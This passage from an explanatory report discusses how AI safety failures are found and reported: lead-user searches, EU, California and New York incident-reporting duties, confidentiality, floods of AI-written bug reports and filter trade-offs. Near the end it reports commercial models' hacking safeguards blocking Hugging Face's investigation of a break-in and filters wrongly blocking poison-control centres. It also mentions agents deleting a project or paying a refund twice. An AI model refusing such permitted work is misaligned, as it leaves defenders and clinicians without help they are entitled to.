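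Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, observed that many researchers had cited the trial but none seemed to have examined it thoroughly. The trial provides reasonable evidence that looking for lead users can produce ambitious ideas, but weak evidence that doing so multiplies sales by eight, and no evidence about safety.

No AI developer appears to have published a search for lead users in safety. A developer could start one by choosing a trend, such as agents working unattended for longer. Its usage data might show which customers already run agents overnight or write unusually detailed rules for them. It could interview those customers and ask each to name someone who had gone further. The developer could also talk to people outside AI, such as bank staff who design rules requiring two people to approve a payment, or engineers who keep factory robots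 away from workers.

Software might help with the first step, finding lead users. In *Identifying Lead Users on Social Media to Foster Digital Innovation*, Luo, Liu and Cui (2025) used a language model to score Reddit users on the traits of lead users and combined those scores with data on their behaviour. They tested this on innovation in general, not safety. A method like this would also favour people who post a lot, and could miss a hospital's best safety engineer if that person doesn't use Reddit.

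A developer could improve on 3M's trial by randomly choosing 10 of 20 product teams to carry out a lead-user search, giving the other 10 the same time and money to develop ideas their own way, and later comparing how often each group's fixes prevented harm. Sales forecasts would be a poor measure, because the best safety fix might be one that few customers would pay for.

### Which laws require reports

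Governments can require people to report failures they would rather keep quiet. The strongest duty for deployers is in the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't apply yet. Article 26(5) will require the deployer of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, to report a serious incident immediately to the provider, and then to the distributor or importer and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

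The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

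| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How quickly | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The provider first, then others including authorities | Immediately | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest incidents | Formally since August 2026, but see below |
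| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state | Within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

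The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes Article 73 as a way to detect risks early. The article is outside the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define those systems. It will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027. The duty on developers of the most powerful models is separate, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out, and is already in force.

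Even when Article 26(5) applies, a deployer's report may not reach the company that trained the model. If the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, the software company would be its provider. The hospital would have to inform that company and the authorities, but not the model's developer. The pharmacist's report would still reach the developer only if the software company passed it on.

The two American laws do not require ordinary deployers to report incidents. Both concern "frontier" models, which take enormous amounts of computing to train, and New York's reporting duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a deployer may report one voluntarily. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary, which could help other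 companies learn from serious failures.

These laws would not cover most of the failures that users and deployers notice. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a much greater risk of catastrophe, so a deleted project would not qualify. The European rules may also not cover failures in a developer's own tests. The marked-up AI Act published by Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, keeps an exemption for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Lower thresholds would catch more failures but would also overwhelm officials with minor reports.

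### Secrecy, too many reports and conflicting needs

A deployer may have its own reasons not to report a failure. A bank whose agent paid the same refund twice might fear its regulator or its customers' lawyers, and the conversation that would explain the failure might contain confidential data. The bank can sometimes avoid sending that data by building an artificial case that reproduces the failure. This takes skilled work, and the bank gains little from it once it has fixed its own system.

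Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by protecting people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots and others, removing names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. An AI equivalent could protect deployers similarly, though removing a bank's name may not hide its identity if only one bank runs that kind of agent.

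Making reports easier to send creates another problem, because AI models can write them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 turned out to be real. Later that spring, he said that many of the AI-assisted reports were now good, but there were still too many. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) covers OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling software flaws that AI finds. The plan draws on experience with the programming language PHP and lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

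Automated sorting can reduce the time developers spend reading reports, but it also discards some real ones. If 2% of 10,000 reports are real and each takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all takes 2,500 hours. A filter that removes 95% of the false reports and keeps 90% of the real ones leaves 670 reports, which take about 168 hours to read. The 20 real reports it rejects are likely to be the unusual ones, so a developer should have people read a random sample of the rejected reports.

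A report can pass every stage and still lead to a fix that harms someone else. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in, commercial models' safeguards against hacking blocked its work. Averages can hide this harm. If a new filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of all requests, most deployers will hardly notice. But if poison-control centres make 1% of all requests and every wrongly blocked request is theirs, the filter blocks a tenth of their requests.

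Developers can reduce the conflict by offering different settings to different deployers, as Anthropic does with its rules for Claude Code. For dangerous subjects, the developer also has to check who is asking for the looser setting, which takes time that a victim doesn't have during an attack. Switching to a model with public weights, as Hugging Face did, would be hard for a small clinic.
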